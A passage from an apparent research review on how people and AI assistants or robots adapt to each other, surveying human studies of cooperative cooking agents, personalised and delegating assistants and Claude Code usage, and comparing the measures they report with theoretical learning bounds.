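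Later work trained agents with more varied partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and starts a tomato soup, although onion soup is more efficient. An agent trained only with efficient partners spoils the soup. Here the person's objective is again unknown to the agent. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent called CoMeDi with partners that follow different conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, people scored higher with CoMeDi than with an expert human partner, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045).

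In 2019, Carroll and colleagues suggested that training one agent in many kitchens might recover much of the lost performance. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that another group later found this to work with people, even using self-play. Zhang and colleagues combined varied kitchens with varied partners. They trained a set of partners in randomly generated kitchens and then trained a new agent with those partners. The agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which it can only do well if it anticipates what its partner will do.

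They tested the new agent with 73 people in two kitchens it had not trained in. Participants played 200 steps with each of six agents and scored significantly more with the new agent than with any of the others, four of which had trained in those kitchens. They also rated it the most likely to adapt to them. The rating is a participant's impression after a short game, and the score is a total, so neither measures how many steps the agent needed to adjust. *CooT* (2025) tests an agent designed to adapt to new partners as it plays, and the people in its human study also change partners after every game.

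### Assistants that learn in conversation

People can adapt to a language model in more ways than to a robot arm, because they can reword a request, explain it, or hand over more of the task. In shopping simulations, Saracay and colleagues measured how often a model found the right item within five turns, but the shoppers were programs. Studies with real people have mostly measured other outcomes.

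In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants talked to four models at once for at least two minutes, or about five turns, and then ranked them. Some models had been personalised with preferences the same person had expressed in an earlier study, so the study tests the result of learning that ended before the conversation began. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), people compared personalised and ordinary responses to 40 everyday situations. They often preferred responses that left them in control, such as ones that asked before acting. A second study in the paper tracked satisfaction and decisions over several sessions while the assistant adapted.

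People also form preferences about how an assistant should find out what they want. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) describes Ditto, a system that builds an interface to draw out what the user has in mind. As participants gained experience with Ditto, they came to prefer certain ways of being asked, and these preferences differed more between people than between tasks. Three of the participants then used it over three days. For the first three sessions, Ditto had no profile of the individual, so if either adapted to the other, it was the user. An assistant like this has to learn both the objective and the best way to ask about it, and the best way to ask changes with use.

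Other researchers have measured how much people delegate to an assistant. In *DoubleAgents* (2025), ten people used an assistant for an hour on each of two consecutive days. They answered questions about alignment, trust and comfort with delegation before the first session and after each one. The three sets of answers can show whether people became more comfortable delegating, but not whether the assistant had learned enough to justify that comfort.

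The largest body of evidence comes from everyday use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to Anthropic's own analysis, reprinted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used the agent for about ten sessions interrupted it in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 percent. But experienced users also let it work without approving each action more often than new users did. New users did this for whole sessions about 20 percent of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

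The guarantees about learning from corrections weaken if people check less as their trust grows. These users stopped checking every step, but they interrupted more often. Their interruption rate doesn't show what share of errors they corrected, because nobody counted the errors they missed. Experienced users also set more ambitious tasks, and people who kept using the agent may already have been different from those who gave up.

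A randomised experiment can separate some of these causes. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) randomly assigned 2,059 people to one of three image generators, without telling them which, and asked them to reproduce a target picture. This let the researchers test how much of any improvement came from a better model and how much from people changing their prompts. One of the three also rewrote prompts without the user's knowledge, so its users were learning to instruct the rewriter and the generator together.

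Learning speed is hard to define in a conversation. The theorems count rounds, and a conversation has no obvious equivalent, since a single message may contain three preferences or none. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) had people decide only once whether to delegate each task, because over many turns it becomes unclear what counts as one piece of evidence or one act of delegation.

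### Experimental measures and theoretical bounds

*Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works and found only seven in which people and AI adapted to each other. Only 11 of the 50 observed people for more than one episode. The table shows how long participants in the main experiments spent with one assistant or robot and what the researchers reported about change over time.

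| Study | People | Contact with one assistant or robot | Main measures | Evidence about speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues | 16 | 1 house | Building actions, ratings | Totals only |
| Aronson and Short, robot arm | 30 | 8 attempts | Successful grasps | Early and late attempts compared |
| Nikolaidis and colleagues | 51 | 3 attempts | Goal reached, trust | Last attempt compared with any attempt |
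| Parekh and Losey, tag | 22 | About 680 rounds | Distance, catches | Learning curve across all players |
| Parekh and Losey, blocks | 11 | 30 rounds | Matching choices | Totals only |
| Carroll and colleagues | 60 | 5 games | Reward | Totals only |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | 200 steps | Reward, ratings | Totals only |

The cost-minimisation experiments recorded the assistant's estimate after every iteration, so they measured the error that a convergence theorem bounds. Researchers could do the same in the Minecraft game by plotting AssistanceZero's error after each of the person's actions, because it calculates a probability for every block and they know the blueprint. They could also count corrections, which the mistake bounds limit. The number of building actions is a less direct measure of learning, because it also depends on how efficiently the person builds.

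Measuring regret requires a benchmark to compare an assistant's score against. In their simulations, Carroll and colleagues had an agent trained with the exact partner it would meet in the test. The difference between that agent's reward and another agent's is the other agent's regret over one game from not knowing the partner. They had no such agent for real people, and training one would take so many games that the person would change during training. In Minecraft, an assistant that sees the blueprint would be a natural benchmark. The expert helper in the human study does not provide that benchmark, because that person could not see the blueprint either.

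A growth rate such as √T becomes visible only over many rounds. Even in the smallest game considered earlier, the bounds of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues are uninformative for at least the first 120 rounds. Only the tag players spent more than 30 rounds with one robot, and they were trying to avoid it.

Parekh and Losey do test a bound of their own, which limits a robot's average cost with new partners after it has trained with *N* partners from the same population. They trained the robot with 10, 20, 30 and 40 simulated partners, and its cost with 1,000 new ones stayed below the limit each time. The bound does not cover people whose habits fall outside that population, or give the number of rounds the robot needs with any one partner. In a separate simulation, partners followed rules that people had suggested in an online survey. RILI's performance dropped at first and recovered over 1,000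 rounds, more than 30 times as many as anyone played in the block experiment.
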